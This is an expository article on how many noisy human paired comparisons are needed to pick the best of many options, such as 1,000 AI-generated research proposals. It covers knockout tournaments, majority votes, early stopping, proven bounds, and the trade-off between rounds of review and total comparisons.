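# How many noisy human comparisons it takes to find the best of many options

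## The problem of choosing the best option from unreliable comparisons

A person who asks an AI system for research proposals can receive 1,000 of them and have money for one. Nobody can hold 1,000 proposals in mind at once, but most people can read two and say which is better, and enough of these comparisons will single out a winner. Statisticians call this the method of paired comparison. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) lists wine tasting, font selection, educational assessment, chess and the development of large language models among the fields that have used the method's best-known model. Because people get some pairs wrong, the number of comparisons needed to find the best proposal, or one close to it, with a given probability depends partly on mathematics and partly on how people err, and making that many comparisons may take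 more time than anyone has.

### The count when no judgment is wrong

The n items are called options. A comparison is a human judge's choice of one option from a pair, and ties are not allowed.

Suppose the judge never errs. The judge compares two options, keeps the better one, compares it with a third, and continues until every option has been considered. With n options, this takes n − 1 comparisons, or 999 for the 1,000 proposals. Acharya, Falahatgar and colleagues (2018) note in *Maximum Selection and Sorting with Adversarial Comparators* that no procedure can use fewer. An option that has never lost might still be the best, so n − 1 options must each lose at least once before a single candidate remains, and every comparison produces exactly one loser.

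A knockout tournament pairs the options, keeps the winners and repeats until one remains. It takes n − 1 comparisons for n options, according to *tournament*, an entry in the dictionary of algorithms from NIST, the US standards institute. It saves time when several people share the work. With 1,000 options, all 500 first-round comparisons can happen at once, and the tournament takes ten rounds.

The one-by-one scan and the knockout are both adaptive, meaning that earlier answers decide which pair comes next. Someone who had to list the comparisons in advance would need to include all 499,500 pairs. If the list left out even one pair, those two options might be the top two. Each would then win all its listed comparisons, and there would be no way to tell which was better.

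### Two different probabilities of being wrong

When the judge can err, the error rate p is the probability that the judge picks the worse option in a single comparison. It is below 1/2, because at 1/2 the judge's answers would be no more informative than coin tosses. The failure probability δ is the probability that the whole procedure returns an option other than the one sought.

These two numbers can be very far apart. Suppose p = 0.3, so that the judge is right seven times in ten. To win a knockout among 1,000 proposals, the best one has to win about ten matches in a row, which happens with probability 0.7¹⁰, or roughly 3%. The one-by-one scan does worse with the same 999 comparisons. The best proposal must beat the current leader when its turn comes and then beat every later proposal, which is very unlikely unless its turn comes near the end. Averaged over random orders, its chance is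 (0.7 + 0.7² + 0.7³ + …)/1000, or about 0.23%, compared with 0.1% for a proposal picked at random.

Both figures assume that errors are independent, even when the judge has seen the pair before, so repeating a comparison adds information. Repetition does not correct persistent errors, which recur each time the same pair is compared.

### What the person wants to find

The number of comparisons needed depends on the goal as well as on the judge. The strictest goal when picking a single winner is to find the exact best option. But if the top two proposals are almost equally good, most of the comparisons go into telling them apart, and the person gains almost nothing from picking the better one.

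Finding the best option can even be impossible. Acharya and colleagues study a judge who is always right when two options differ by more than one unit of quality and whose answers are arbitrary otherwise. If three options are worth 0, 1 and 2, the judge must prefer 2 to 0, but may also prefer 0 to 1 and 1 to 2. Each option then has one win and one loss, so the comparisons can't distinguish them, and any procedure returns the worst option a third of the time.

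This is why there is interest in finding a near-best option. The term commonly means either an option among the k highest ranked or an option that loses to the best with probability at most 1/2 + ε for some small ε. The difference matters when many of the top proposals are close in quality. The twentieth-ranked proposal may then lose to the best only 52% of the time, which makes it near-best for ε = 0.02 but not for k = 10.

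Ranking all the options takes many more comparisons than finding the best one. There are n! possible orders, and each comparison can at best halve the number that remain possible, so even a judge who never errs needs at least log₂(n!) comparisons. For 1,000 proposals, that is about 8,530. Merge sort, which merges short sorted lists into longer ones, needs fewer than n log₂ n, or about 9,970. Most of these comparisons would determine the order of proposals below first place, which doesn't matter to someone with one grant to give.

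### One pair, judged many times

With independent errors the obvious remedy is to judge each pair several times and go with the majority. If m is odd and each judgment errs with probability p, the majority names the worse option whenever more than half of the m judgments do:

$$P(\text{majority wrong}) = \sum_{k=(m+1)/2}^{m} \binom{m}{k} p^k (1-p)^{m-k}.$$

Each term is the probability of exactly k wrong judgments. For m = 9 and p = 0.3 the sum runs from five wrong judgments to nine:

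$$126(0.3)^5(0.7)^4 + 84(0.3)^6(0.7)^3 + 36(0.3)^7(0.7)^2 + 9(0.3)^8(0.7) + (0.3)^9.$$

The terms are 0.0735, 0.0210, 0.0039, 0.0004 and 0.00002, which add up to 0.099. Nine judgments therefore reduce the error on this pair from 30% to about 10%, and fifteen reduce it to about 5%. Extra judgments help less and less, but three still leave an error of 21.6%.

Even a 5% chance of error per match adds up, because the best proposal has to win about ten matches. The table shows the results when a majority vote decides every match of the knockout among 1,000 proposals, again with p = 0.3.

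| Judgments per match | Majority wrong on one pair | Comparisons in total | Best proposal wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 999 | 3% |
| 3 | 21.6% | 2,997 | 9% |
| 9 | 9.9% | 8,991 | 35% |
| 15 | 5.0% | 14,985 | 60% |

*Computing with Noisy Information* (Feige, Raghavan and colleagues, 1994) starts from a simple method, which is to repeat each comparison until the majority is wrong with probability at most δ/n. The chance that any of the n − 1 results is wrong is then at most the sum of their separate chances, which is below δ. The number of repetitions needed grows with the logarithm of n/δ. For 1,000 proposals, δ = 0.1 and p = 0.3, the method takes 79 judgments per pair, or nearly 79,000 in all.

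That approach is far too cautious because it requires every result to be right, including those between two mediocre proposals, where a mistake does no harm. In a knockout run this way, the best proposal would win about 99.9% of the time, when the person had asked for only 90%. Better procedures need far fewer comparisons, and Feige and colleagues proved the minimum number, up to a constant factor.

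### Where the method came from

The idea that a human verdict is a noisy measurement comes from psychology. In 1927 the Chicago psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, began from the observation that people give different answers about the same pair on different occasions. His examples were handwriting specimens and children's drawings as well as weights and shades of grey. He supposed that the excellence a judge perceives in a specimen fluctuates around a typical value, and that the judge prefers whichever specimen seems better at that moment. If S₁ and S₂ are the typical values, σ₁ and σ₂ the sizes of the fluctuations and r the correlation between them, the law reads

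$$S_1 - S_2 = x_{12}\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2r\sigma_1\sigma_2},$$

where x₁₂ is the point on the normal curve that matches the share of judgments in favour of specimen 1. In the simplest case the fluctuations are equal and uncorrelated, and the root becomes √2 times their common size. A judge who is right 70% of the time is then looking at two specimens about 0.74 of a fluctuation apart.

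An error rate alone is not enough to determine how much better one option is than another. In *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, Thurstone gives an example with three specimens, A, B and C. Judges prefer B to A in 71% of judgments and C to B in 71%, but the two differences in quality are unequal because the specimens' perceived quality fluctuates by different amounts.

A year after the law appeared, the mathematician Ernst Zermelo took up the same problem for chess. He gave each player a strength u and set the chance that player r beats player s at u_r/(u_r + u_s), so that strengths of 7 and 3 give the stronger player a 70% chance. He tried the method on the New York tournament of 1924. According to Glickman's *Introductory note to 1928*, the field then lay mostly dormant for about 25 years, until Frederick Mosteller developed Thurstone's approach and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published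 Zermelo's formula again in 1952, apparently without knowing of him. It is now called the Bradley-Terry model. Hamilton and colleagues report that this model and Thurstone's usually give very similar results, so the choice between them hardly matters in practice.

All of this work aimed to measure every item on a scale. Interest in picking only the winner owes a good deal to the statistician H. A. David and his "Tournaments and Paired Comparisons" (1959). In an interview published as *A Conversation with H. A. David* (Balakrishnan and Nagaraja, 2004), he traced the idea to a lecture on paired comparisons that the statistician Maurice Kendall gave in Melbourne in 1956. David, a keen chess player, saw that two brands of coffee in a taste test compete for the drinker's preference much as two players compete in a chess game. One can therefore ask the same questions about a taste test as about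 a tournament, such as how often the best entrant wins and how many games it takes.

A Virginia Polytechnic Institute thesis of the same year, *Some aspects of paired-comparison experiments* (1959), examined those two questions for the round robin (every pair meets), the repeated knockout and double elimination. It noted that comparing every pair may be wasteful when the aim is only to find the best. *On the Probability of Winning with Different Tournament Procedures* (Searls, 1963) did the same for four kinds of tournament with eight players. A round robin of n players has 2^(n(n−1)/2) possible outcomes, about 268 million for eight players, and *The efficacy of tournament designs* uses simulation because exact calculation fails for large tournaments with complicated structures. For 1,000 options, one needs a bound on how the number of comparisons grows with the number of options, which computer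 scientists later supplied.

### What the simple model takes for granted

The calculations with p = 0.3 rest on assumptions about people that may well be false.

These models assume that the options have one true order, so one option in every pair is better. Thurstone was already uneasy about this when he extended his law from one judge to many. He thought it safe for a group only if the group was not ["split in some curious way with prejudices"]. If some reviewers care about novelty, others about feasibility and others about cost, a majority may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, even though nobody has made a mistake. To choose a winner, it is often enough to assume that there is a Condorcet winner, an option that beats each other option more often than not. The other options then need no consistent order. The cycle above fails even this weaker condition, because each option loses to another.

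They also assume that every pair is equally hard. This contradicts the Bradley–Terry formula, under which the odds multiply. If A beats B at odds of 7 to 3 and B beats C at 7 to 3, then A beats C at 49 to 9, or 84% of the time, whereas a constant error rate would give 70%. The gap Δ, the amount by which the better option's chance of winning exceeds 1/2, is then 0.34 for the distant pair and 0.2 for each neighbouring one. Feige and colleagues relax the assumption by requiring only that each answer be right with at least some fixed probability. This allows for easy pairs but not for near-ties, which could be common among 1,000 proposals from one AI system.

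Independence may be the assumption most likely to fail. Fifteen judgments of a pair can come from one person asked fifteen times, who will probably remember the earlier answers, or from fifteen people asked once each, who may all be swayed by the same confident prose. The binomial sum is the same in both cases and accounts for neither problem. If most reviewers prefer the worse proposal on one pair in ten, the majority's error rate on a randomly chosen pair approaches 10% rather than zero as reviewers are added.

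## Proven bounds when every comparison errs at the same rate

The simple model assumes that the options have one true order, errors are independent, and the error rate p is known and the same for every pair. Under these assumptions, mathematicians have worked out almost exactly how many comparisons it takes to find the best option. The example here uses 1,024 options, which a knockout tournament narrows to one in exactly ten rounds, with p = 0.3 and a target of finding the best option 95% of the time.

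The simple method is to repeat every comparison enough times that the majority is wrong with probability at most δ/n. With δ = 0.05 and n = 1,024, this takes 87 judgments per pair, or 89,001 in all. A million options would need roughly 160 judgments per pair, because the allowed error per comparison shrinks as the number of options grows.

### A knockout whose matches get longer

Feige and colleagues removed this growth with a knockout whose early matches are short and whose late matches are long. Options meet once in the first round, three times in the second, five times in the third and so on, and the majority decides each match. They liken it to the NBA championship. Round i has n/2ⁱ matches of 2i − 1 games each, so the total is

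$$n\left(\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{3}{4} + \tfrac{5}{8} + \tfrac{7}{16} + \dots\right) < 3n.$$

The infinite series adds up to exactly 3. Long matches in the late rounds add little to the total because so few options remain. The final takes 19 games, compared with 512 single-game matches in the first round.

The best option's risk of elimination is 30% in the first round, 21.6% in the second, 16.3% in the third and 3.3% in the tenth. The risks fall fast enough that their sum stays bounded however many rounds there are. With 1,024 options, the schedule uses 3,049 comparisons, and multiplying the best option's chances of surviving each of the ten rounds gives it a 28% chance of winning, compared with 2.8% in a single-game knockout. With 2²⁰ options (about a million), the best option's chance is 24% with the longer matches and 0.08% in a single-game knockout, and the schedule still uses just under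 three comparisons per option.

Feige and colleagues raise the best option's chance of winning by multiplying the length of every match by a constant times log(1/δ), which keeps the total number of games proportional to n log(1/δ). In the example, a factor of 17 is enough to raise the chance from 28% to the desired 95%. The matches then have 17, 51, 85 games and so on, for a total of 51,833, and the best option wins 95.8% of the time.

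That schedule uses too many comparisons in the second and third rounds. The best option's risk of losing its match is 4% in the first round but only 0.14% in the second. Adding two games to every match takes 1,024 more comparisons in the first round and only two more in the final, so it makes sense for the risk to roughly halve each round, as the number of matches does. At p = 0.3, seven or eight extra games per match roughly halve the risk. A schedule that starts with 21 games per match and adds eight each round has a 95.3% chance of finding the best option and uses 29,587 comparisons, about 29 per option.

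| Games per match, by round | Comparisons | Best option wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in every round | 1,023 | 2.8% |
| 1, 3, 5, …, 19 | 3,049 | 28% |
| 21, 29, 37, …, 93 | 29,587 | 95.3% |
| 39 in every round | 39,897 | 95.7% |
| 17, 51, 85, …, 323 | 51,833 | 95.8% |
| 87 in every round | 89,001 | 99.95% |

Raising the chance of finding the best option from 28% to 95% takes almost ten times as many comparisons. The 1, 3, 5 schedule shows why the logarithm of n disappears from the bound, but it is unsuitable as it stands when the judge is wrong 30% of the time.

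Feige and colleagues also proved that every procedure needs at least a constant times n log(1/δ) comparisons to find the best option, so later work could improve only the constant.

### Stopping a match when one side is far enough ahead

All these schedules fix the number of games in a match in advance. If one option wins the first nine games of a planned 21, the remaining twelve are almost useless, so it makes sense to stop early. Gu and Xu (2023), in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*, give a full proof of how many comparisons this saves.

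Their rule starts from even odds on which option is better and updates them after every answer by Bayes' rule. Each answer multiplies the odds by (1 − p)/p or divides them by it. Two opposite answers cancel, so the only thing that matters is the lead, meaning the number of wins by which one option is ahead. The judge stops when the lead reaches some number a. At that point the leader is the worse option with probability

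$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{a}}.$$

The better option's lead grows by 1 − 2p per comparison on average, so stopping once either option leads by a takes at most a/(1 − 2p) comparisons on average. With an error rate of p = 0.3, stopping at a lead of five picks the wrong option 1.4% of the time and takes about 12 comparisons. Stopping at a lead of twelve brings the error below the 0.05/1,024 required by the simple method and takes 30 comparisons on average, compared with 87 for the fixed majority vote.

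The same rule improves the knockout. If the first round requires a lead of five, the second a lead of six, and so on up to fourteen in the final, the best option wins 97.5% of the time and the expected total is about 15,100 comparisons. This is half as many comparisons as the best fixed schedule in the table uses, with a higher chance of success.

The saving depends on knowing p. Suppose the person plans for p = 0.3 and the judge's true error rate is 0.4. A match decided by a lead of five then picks the wrong option 11.6% of the time. The knockout with rising leads uses about 25,600 comparisons, and the best option wins only 69% of the time. The only sign of the wrong estimate would be that matches take longer than expected.

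### Why a full ranking costs more

Feige and colleagues proved that sorting all the options takes on the order of n log(n/δ) comparisons, whereas finding the best takes on the order of n log(1/δ). Sorting takes more comparisons even when the judge never errs, and noise adds to the number needed because a mistake on any neighbouring pair makes the ranking wrong. A sorted list of 1,024 options has 1,023 such pairs, so the probability of error on each must be around 1/n. Finding the best option doesn't require that accuracy on every neighbouring pair.

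Gu and Xu found the exact leading cost of a full sort whose failure probability tends to zero as n grows:

$$\left(\frac{1}{I(p)} + \frac{1}{(1-2p)\log_2\frac{1-p}{p}}\right) n \log_2 n,$$

where I(p) = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the information in one answer, measured in bits. The first term pays for finding the right order among n! candidates, and the second for making sure of the neighbouring pairs. At p = 0.3 an answer carries only 0.12 bits, compared with one full bit from a faultless judge. For 1,024 options the formula comes to about 107,000 comparisons, seven times the 15,100 of the knockout with rising leads. With a million options the sort takes about 209 comparisons per option and the knockout still takes about 15.

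Finding the k highest-ranked options, for k up to half of n, falls between the two. Feige and colleagues showed that it takes on the order of n log(k/δ) comparisons. For small k, their method runs a knockout careful enough that none of the top k is likely to lose to a worse option, then removes the winners one at a time, replaying only the matches each removal affects. For k = 10 and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is 5.3, compared with 3.0 for a single winner, so finding the top ten correctly need not take many more comparisons than finding the best option. How many more is unclear, because the exact constant for finding the k-th best was still an open problem in Gu, Li and Xu (2025), *Tight Bounds for Noisy Computation of High-Influence Functions, Connectivity, and Threshold*.

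Braverman, Mao and Weinberg (2016), in *Parallel Algorithms for Select and Partition with Noisy Comparisons*, proved that finding the median of n options takes on the order of n log n noisy comparisons, even if the procedure may fail a third of the time. Finding the best option with that success rate takes only order n. They call the difference surprising, since both tasks take order n without noise. Their results also show that finding the best takes order n log n if the failure probability must shrink like a power of 1/n.

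### The exact constant for the best option

Feige and colleagues left a gap between what their knockout uses and what they could prove necessary, and the gap widens without limit as p approaches 0 or 1/2. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Noisy Computing of the OR and MAX Functions*, closed it for small failure probabilities. As δ goes to 0, the expected number of comparisons that is both necessary and sufficient approaches

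$$\frac{n \ln(1/\delta)}{D}, \qquad D = (1-2p)\ln\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

D is the average amount by which a comparison shifts the logarithm of the odds toward the correct answer. Each comparison shifts it by ln((1 − p)/p), in the right direction with probability 1 − p and in the wrong one with probability p. Reducing the odds of a mistake to about δ takes a net shift of ln(1/δ).

The proof that fewer comparisons cannot be enough uses two possible rankings. In the first, option A is the best. The second moves any other option, B, to the top and leaves the rest in the same order. A reliable procedure must return A under the first ranking and B under the second. Only comparisons between B and the options above it in the first ranking help tell the two apart, because the answers to all other comparisons are equally likely under both.

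A comparison can therefore help with just one choice of B, namely the lower-ranked member of the pair. There are n − 1 possible choices. If the procedure makes m comparisons on average, at least one B gets no more than m/(n − 1) useful comparisons, which yield at most mD/(n − 1) units of evidence. An inequality due to Bretagnolle and Huber turns this into a floor on failure: in at least one of the two worlds, the procedure returns the wrong option with probability at least ¼e^(−mD/(n−1)). Requiring this to be no more than δ gives

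$$m \ge \frac{(n-1)\ln\frac{1}{4\delta}}{D}.$$

For large n, this is nearly n ln(1/(4δ))/D. The argument also covers adaptive procedures, because it holds however the procedure chooses its pairs. The table shows the bound at δ = 0.05.

| Error rate p | D | Lower bound per option | Lower bound for 1,024 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.832 | 1.9 | 1,979 |
| 0.3 | 0.339 | 4.7 | 4,858 |
| 0.4 | 0.081 | 19.8 | 20,303 |

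These are worst-case expected counts. Each is the average number of comparisons over the judge's errors, for the true order of the options that makes this average largest. A single run can take fewer or more comparisons.

Near p = 1/2, D is close to 2(1 − 2p)², so halving the judge's edge over a coin toss, as happens when p rises from 0.3 to 0.4, roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. The formula is less useful when the judge is accurate. For p = 0.1 it gives 0.9 comparisons per option, slightly fewer than even a faultless judge needs.

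To show that the formula can be attained, Zhu and colleagues use a filter:

1. Put each option into a random sample with probability 1/ln n, and run a knockout within the sample.
2. Compare every option outside the sample with the sample's winner, ending each match when the lead is large enough.
3. Run a final knockout among the sample's winner and the options that beat it.

The procedure can lose the best option at any of the three steps, each with probability at most δ, so it fails with probability at most 3δ. Since δ appears only inside a logarithm, the factor of 3 hardly affects the number of comparisons when δ is small. For large n, the sample and the group of finalists are both small fractions of n, so nearly all comparisons occur in the second step, which compares each option with a single opponent and uses about ln(1/δ)/D comparisons per option.

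With 1,024 options, the sample has about 148 members. If the filter requires a lead of five and both knockouts require leads that start at six and rise by one per round, the whole procedure takes about 13,500 comparisons on average and fails at most about 3.5% of the time. The filter uses about 10,600 of those comparisons. About 19 options reach the final knockout: the sample's winner, about six that are truly better than it, and about a dozen worse ones that passed the filter by luck.

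This is only slightly below the 15,100 comparisons of the plain knockout with rising leads. The knockout's total has the same leading term. If its first round requires a lead of a, the expected number of comparisons is at most n(a + 1)/(1 − 2p), and the chance of failure is at most a fixed multiple of (p/(1 − p))ᵃ. As δ shrinks, a grows in proportion to ln(1/δ), the extra 1 becomes negligible, and the total again approaches n ln(1/δ)/D. The filter is convenient for the proof, and a person with 1,024 proposals could use either method.

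At δ = 0.05, the true minimum lies between the lower bound of 4,858 comparisons and the roughly 13,500 that the filter uses. The formula n ln(1/δ)/D gives about 9,050, but at this δ that number is not a proven minimum, and no procedure is known to reach it. Guarantees are weaker for people who must fix the number of comparisons in advance, for instance because they have to book reviewers. In a companion paper, *On the Optimal Bounds for Noisy Computing* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), the proven upper and lower bounds for this case agree only up to a constant factor, and only if p and δ do not both become very small.

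### Total comparisons against rounds of waiting

When twenty people share the work instead of one, the number of rounds matters as well as the total number of comparisons. A round is a batch of comparisons that can all go out at once because none depends on another's answer. Braverman and colleagues point out that in crowdsourcing each round lasts as long as it takes to send out the tasks and collect the replies. A round might take a week when students grade one another's work, and conference review schedules barely leave time for one.

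Early stopping forces the comparisons in a match to happen one after another, because whether the match needs another comparison depends on the last answer. In the knockout with leads from five to fourteen, the average match lengths across the ten rounds add up to 237 comparisons, and each round must also wait for its slowest match. The fixed schedule that starts with 21, 29 and 37 comparisons per match uses twice as many comparisons, but different judges can make all the comparisons in a round at the same time, so the knockout takes only ten sequential steps.

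That assumes many judges can look at the same option at once, which is easy for a text but impossible for a single prototype or a football team. Feige and colleagues studied the case where each option takes part in at most one comparison at a time. Their 1, 3, 5 knockout, lengthened to reach failure probability δ, then needs on the order of log n · log(n/δ) rounds. They also found another tournament that needs only on the order of log(n/δ) rounds.

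The second tournament places the options at the nodes of a binary tree. In each step the options form groups of three, a node and its two children, and the winner of each group takes the upper place. The grouping alternates between even and odd levels, so an option that keeps winning moves up towards the root. A counter rises each time the option at the root wins and falls each time it loses, and that option is replaced only if it loses when the counter is at zero. The procedure also removes the lowest levels as it goes, which keeps the total number of comparisons at order n log(1/δ). The proof uses a constant of 256, which puts the guaranteed number of steps in the thousands for 1,024 options. The plain schedule of 21, 29, 37 games needs 570 rounds under the same rule.

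If judges can work on copies, far fewer rounds are enough. Goyal and Saks, in *Rounds vs Queries Trade-off in Noisy Computation*, proved that about log* n rounds are necessary and sufficient for a procedure limited to order n noisy comparisons. The function log* n counts how many times one must take the logarithm of n before the result is 1 or less. With base 2, it is 4 for 1,024 and 5 for ten billion. Without noise, a randomised procedure needs only a fixed number of rounds, whatever the size of n. Noise therefore makes the number of rounds grow with n, but too slowly to matter in any real selection.

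The function log* n appears because eliminating options frees up comparisons for the survivors. Suppose the first round makes ten comparisons per option and one option in a hundred survives. The second round can then make a thousand comparisons per survivor with the same total. The share of poor options that survive a round by luck falls exponentially in the number of comparisons per option, so that number grows as a tower of exponents over the rounds, and log* n is the height of the tower needed to reach n.

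Cohen-Addad, Mallmann-Trenn and Mathieu (2018), in *Instance-Optimality in the Noisy Value-and Comparison-Model*, worked out the trade-off between rounds and comparisons. With a fixed chance of success and r rounds, finding the best of n options takes about n · log log … log n comparisons, where the number of logarithms is r minus a constant. They also proved that no procedure can do better, except by saving a constant number of rounds.

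Their procedure filters twice. It draws a random sample of about n^(2/3) options and, from within it, a smaller one of about n^(1/3). It finds the best option in the smaller sample by judging all its pairs at once, and uses that option to filter the larger sample. It then uses the best remaining option in the larger sample to filter the full set, and finds the winner by judging all pairs among the options that are left. The proof uses far more repetitions than are needed in practice. For example, to judge all pairs of a set in one round, it uses 48 log(n/δ) + 1 judgments per pair, which is nearly 700 for 1,024 options, when 87 would be enough.

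With numbers fitted to the example, a plan of this type takes six rounds:

1. Draw about 100 options at random, pick 10 of them, and judge all 45 pairs among the 10, 31 times each.
2. Compare the rest of the 100 with the winner, 23 times each.
3. Judge all pairs among those that get through, 35 times each, to find a yardstick that ranks about tenth overall.
4. Compare all the other options with the yardstick, 19 times each.
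5. Compare the 40 or so that get through with the yardstick again, 61 times each.
6. Judge all pairs among the ten or so that are left, 55 times each.

This comes to about 34,000 comparisons on average, with about a 4% chance of failure. Most of that risk comes from step 4, where the best option has a 3.3% chance of losing to the yardstick.

The other extreme is to send out all the comparisons in a single round, which must then include every pair. With 87 judgments on each of the 523,776 pairs, one can reliably identify the best option as the one that wins all its majority votes. In the companion paper, Zhu and colleagues show that any procedure with a list fixed in advance needs at least order n² comparisons. It is unclear whether the additional factor of log n in the known methods is necessary.

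| Procedure for 1,024 options, p = 0.3, success at least 95% | Comparisons | Rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Knockout with rising leads | 15,100 on average | more than 237 |
| Knockout with 21, 29, 37, … games | 29,587 | 10 |
| Two samples, then filtering | 34,000 on average | 6 |
| All pairs at once | 45.6 million | 1 |

Going from ten rounds to six requires about 15% more comparisons, which a team that waits a week for each batch of reviews would gladly accept. Going down to one round requires more than a thousand times as many. Early stopping suits a single judge, because it halves the number of comparisons and the judge loses no time by waiting for the previous answer.

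## Proven bounds when close options are harder to tell apart

The counts given so far for 1,024 options assume that the judge is right 70% of the time on every pair. Real judges are more accurate on some pairs than on others. A reviewer will almost always prefer a good proposal to an incoherent one, but may be close to guessing between two good ones. Pairs of good proposals become more common as a tournament goes on.

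Ren, Liu and Shroff (2019), in *On Sample Complexity Upper and Lower Bounds for Exact Ranking*, object that the older results require knowing in advance a gap Δ by which the better option in every pair beats even odds. This gap is often unknown, and a wrong guess can lead to many more errors. The rule that stops a match at a lead of five errs only 1.4% of the time when Δ = 0.2. On a pair with Δ = 0.01, the match ends after about 25 comparisons and the worse option wins 45% of the time.

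### Why a close pair costs 1/Δ²

Suppose that a judge compares the same pair m times and the better option wins each comparison with probability 1/2 + Δ. The observed share of wins fluctuates around that value with a standard deviation of about 1/(2√m). To see which side of one half the true value lies on, the judge needs this fluctuation to be a good deal smaller than Δ. For a majority vote that errs 5% of the time, Δ must be about 1.645 standard deviations, which gives

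$$m \approx \frac{1.645^2}{4\Delta^2} \approx \frac{0.68}{\Delta^2}.$$

Halving the gap therefore quadruples the number of comparisons. The approximation is good for small gaps and slightly too high for large ones.

This calculation tells the judge how many comparisons to make only if the judge knows Δ. A judge who does not know it can use a test from Wang and Ding (2026), in *Tree-Guided Identify-Then-Exploit*. After n comparisons, the judge stops if the share of wins differs from one half by more than

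$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln\left(2n(n+1)/\delta\right)}{2n}}$$

and otherwise asks again. Here δ is the allowed error on this one pair. The chance that the observed share is off by more than this margin after exactly n comparisons is at most δ/(n(n + 1)). Those chances add up to δ over all n, so the judge may look at the tally after every comparison without exceeding the allowed error.

The table shows how many comparisons each method needs at an error of 5%. The last column shows when the margin becomes narrower than Δ, which is roughly when the test stops.

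| Gap Δ | Better option wins | Majority vote, gap known | Open-ended test, gap unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 90% | 3 | 34 |
| 0.2 | 70% | 15 | 176 |
| 0.1 | 60% | 65 | 861 |
| 0.05 | 55% | 270 | 4,060 |
| 0.01 | 51% | 6,800 | 137,000 |

Not knowing the gap multiplies the number of comparisons needed here by 11 to 20. Sharper margins would reduce this factor but could not remove it entirely. Wang and Ding cite a theorem by Farrell showing that any test that works for every unknown gap must use more than a constant times 1/Δ² comparisons for some very small gaps. The extra factor is only of order ln ln(1/Δ). If the two options are exactly tied, the open-ended test runs forever with probability at least 1 − δ.

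### How the gaps fit together

If the gaps could take any values, a judge might have to compare every pair. Two conditions rule out such cases, and both concern three options A, B and C, ranked in that order.

Strong stochastic transitivity requires the gap between A and C to be at least as large as the larger of the two gaps between neighbours. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, A must beat C at least 70% of the time. The stochastic triangle inequality requires the gap between A and C to be no larger than the sum of the other two. Here those gaps are 0.2 and 0.1, so A can beat C at most 80% of the time.

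The Bradley-Terry model meets both conditions. For example, with the earlier odds of 7 to 3, the distant gap of 0.34 lies between 0.2 and 0.4. The equal-error model also meets them, because all three gaps are the same.

Judges could plausibly violate both strong transitivity and the triangle inequality. For example, if A and B are two versions of one research idea, with A clearly better, and C is a different idea, reviewers might prefer A to B 90% of the time because the two are so easy to compare. They might prefer B to C 60% of the time and A to C only 65% of the time, which violates strong transitivity. The triangle inequality fails if small flaws go unnoticed until they accumulate, so that A beats B 55% of the time and B beats C 55% of the time, but A beats C 80% of the time.

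Real votes can also break the conditions. Ren, Liu and Shroff (2020), in *The Sample Complexity of Best-k Items Selection from Pairwise Comparisons*, tested their procedures on data from an Irish election with 12 candidates and 43,942 votes and on a set of 28 web pages with 1,134 recorded preferences. Neither dataset satisfied the two conditions or even gave a strict order, so they ranked the options by average share of wins. Their procedures assume both conditions but still returned the right answer in every run. That is encouraging, but the simulated judge drew each answer independently from the recorded shares, so the runs tested only the assumptions about gaps and not the assumption of independence.

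### The KNOCKOUT procedure

With unknown gaps, finding the exact best option can take arbitrarily long, because the top two may be almost tied. Falahatgar, Pichapati and colleagues (2017), in *Maximum Selection and Ranking under Noisy Comparisons*, therefore accept any option that loses to the best with probability at most 1/2 + ε. Their procedure, KNOCKOUT, is a knockout tournament in which each round has its own tolerance and its own allowance for failure:

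$$\varepsilon_i = \frac{(2^{1/3}-1)\,\varepsilon}{2^{i/3}}, \qquad \delta_i = \frac{\delta}{2^i}.$$

In round i, the judge compares each pair at most

$$\frac{1}{2\varepsilon_i^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta_i}$$

times and keeps the option with more wins. The cap is large enough that an option ahead by a gap of ε_i or more loses the match with probability at most δ_i.

The proof follows the best option still in the tournament. If its opponent in round i is worse by at least ε_i, it survives with probability at least 1 − δ_i. If the opponent is closer than that, the best option may lose, but the best survivor of the round ranks at or above that opponent, so by strong transitivity it is less than ε_i worse than the eliminated option. By the triangle inequality, the total loss is at most the sum of the losses in each round. The tolerances ε_i sum to at most ε and the allowed failure probabilities δ_i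 sum to at most δ, so the final winner is within ε of the best option with probability at least 1 − δ.

The cube root controls the cost. From one round to the next, the tolerance shrinks by a factor of 1.26, so the cap grows by a factor of about 1.59, apart from a slowly growing logarithm. The number of matches halves. Total cost per round therefore falls roughly geometrically, and the sum is of order

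$$\frac{n}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}.$$

No procedure can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor. An earlier method by Yue and Joachims needed about log n times as many comparisons. KNOCKOUT avoids this extra factor for the same reason as the knockout with lengthening matches. The guarantee also holds when strong transitivity partly fails, but with more comparisons. If the gap between distant options can be smaller than the gap between neighbouring ones by a factor of up to γ, the number of comparisons grows by a factor of γ².

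The constant factor, however, is very large. With ε = δ = 0.05, the first-round tolerance is only about 0.0103, and the procedure allows up to 20,600 comparisons for each first-round pair. With 1,024 options, the final alone may take 3.2 million comparisons, and the caps over all ten rounds add up to about 66 million, or about 64,500 per option. For the same number of options, the equal-error formula n ln(1/δ)/D with a gap of 0.05 on every pair gives a total of about 153,000.

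KNOCKOUT matches rarely reach their cap on comparisons, because a match ends early once an option's share of wins is far enough from one half. In the first round, a pair needs about 37 comparisons if its gap is 0.4, about 174 if it is 0.2, and about 750 if it is 0.1. Only pairs with gaps below roughly 0.014 tend to reach the cap. If every pair had a gap of 0.2, the tournament would take around 190,000 comparisons. The knockout with rising leads needs 15,100 for the same set, but it requires a known gap.

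KNOCKOUT's worst case is a set of options that are all nearly tied. Every match then runs to its cap, and the procedure uses tens of millions of comparisons even though any option would satisfy the guarantee. A person who noticed that every match was approaching its cap would do better to stop and pick any option.

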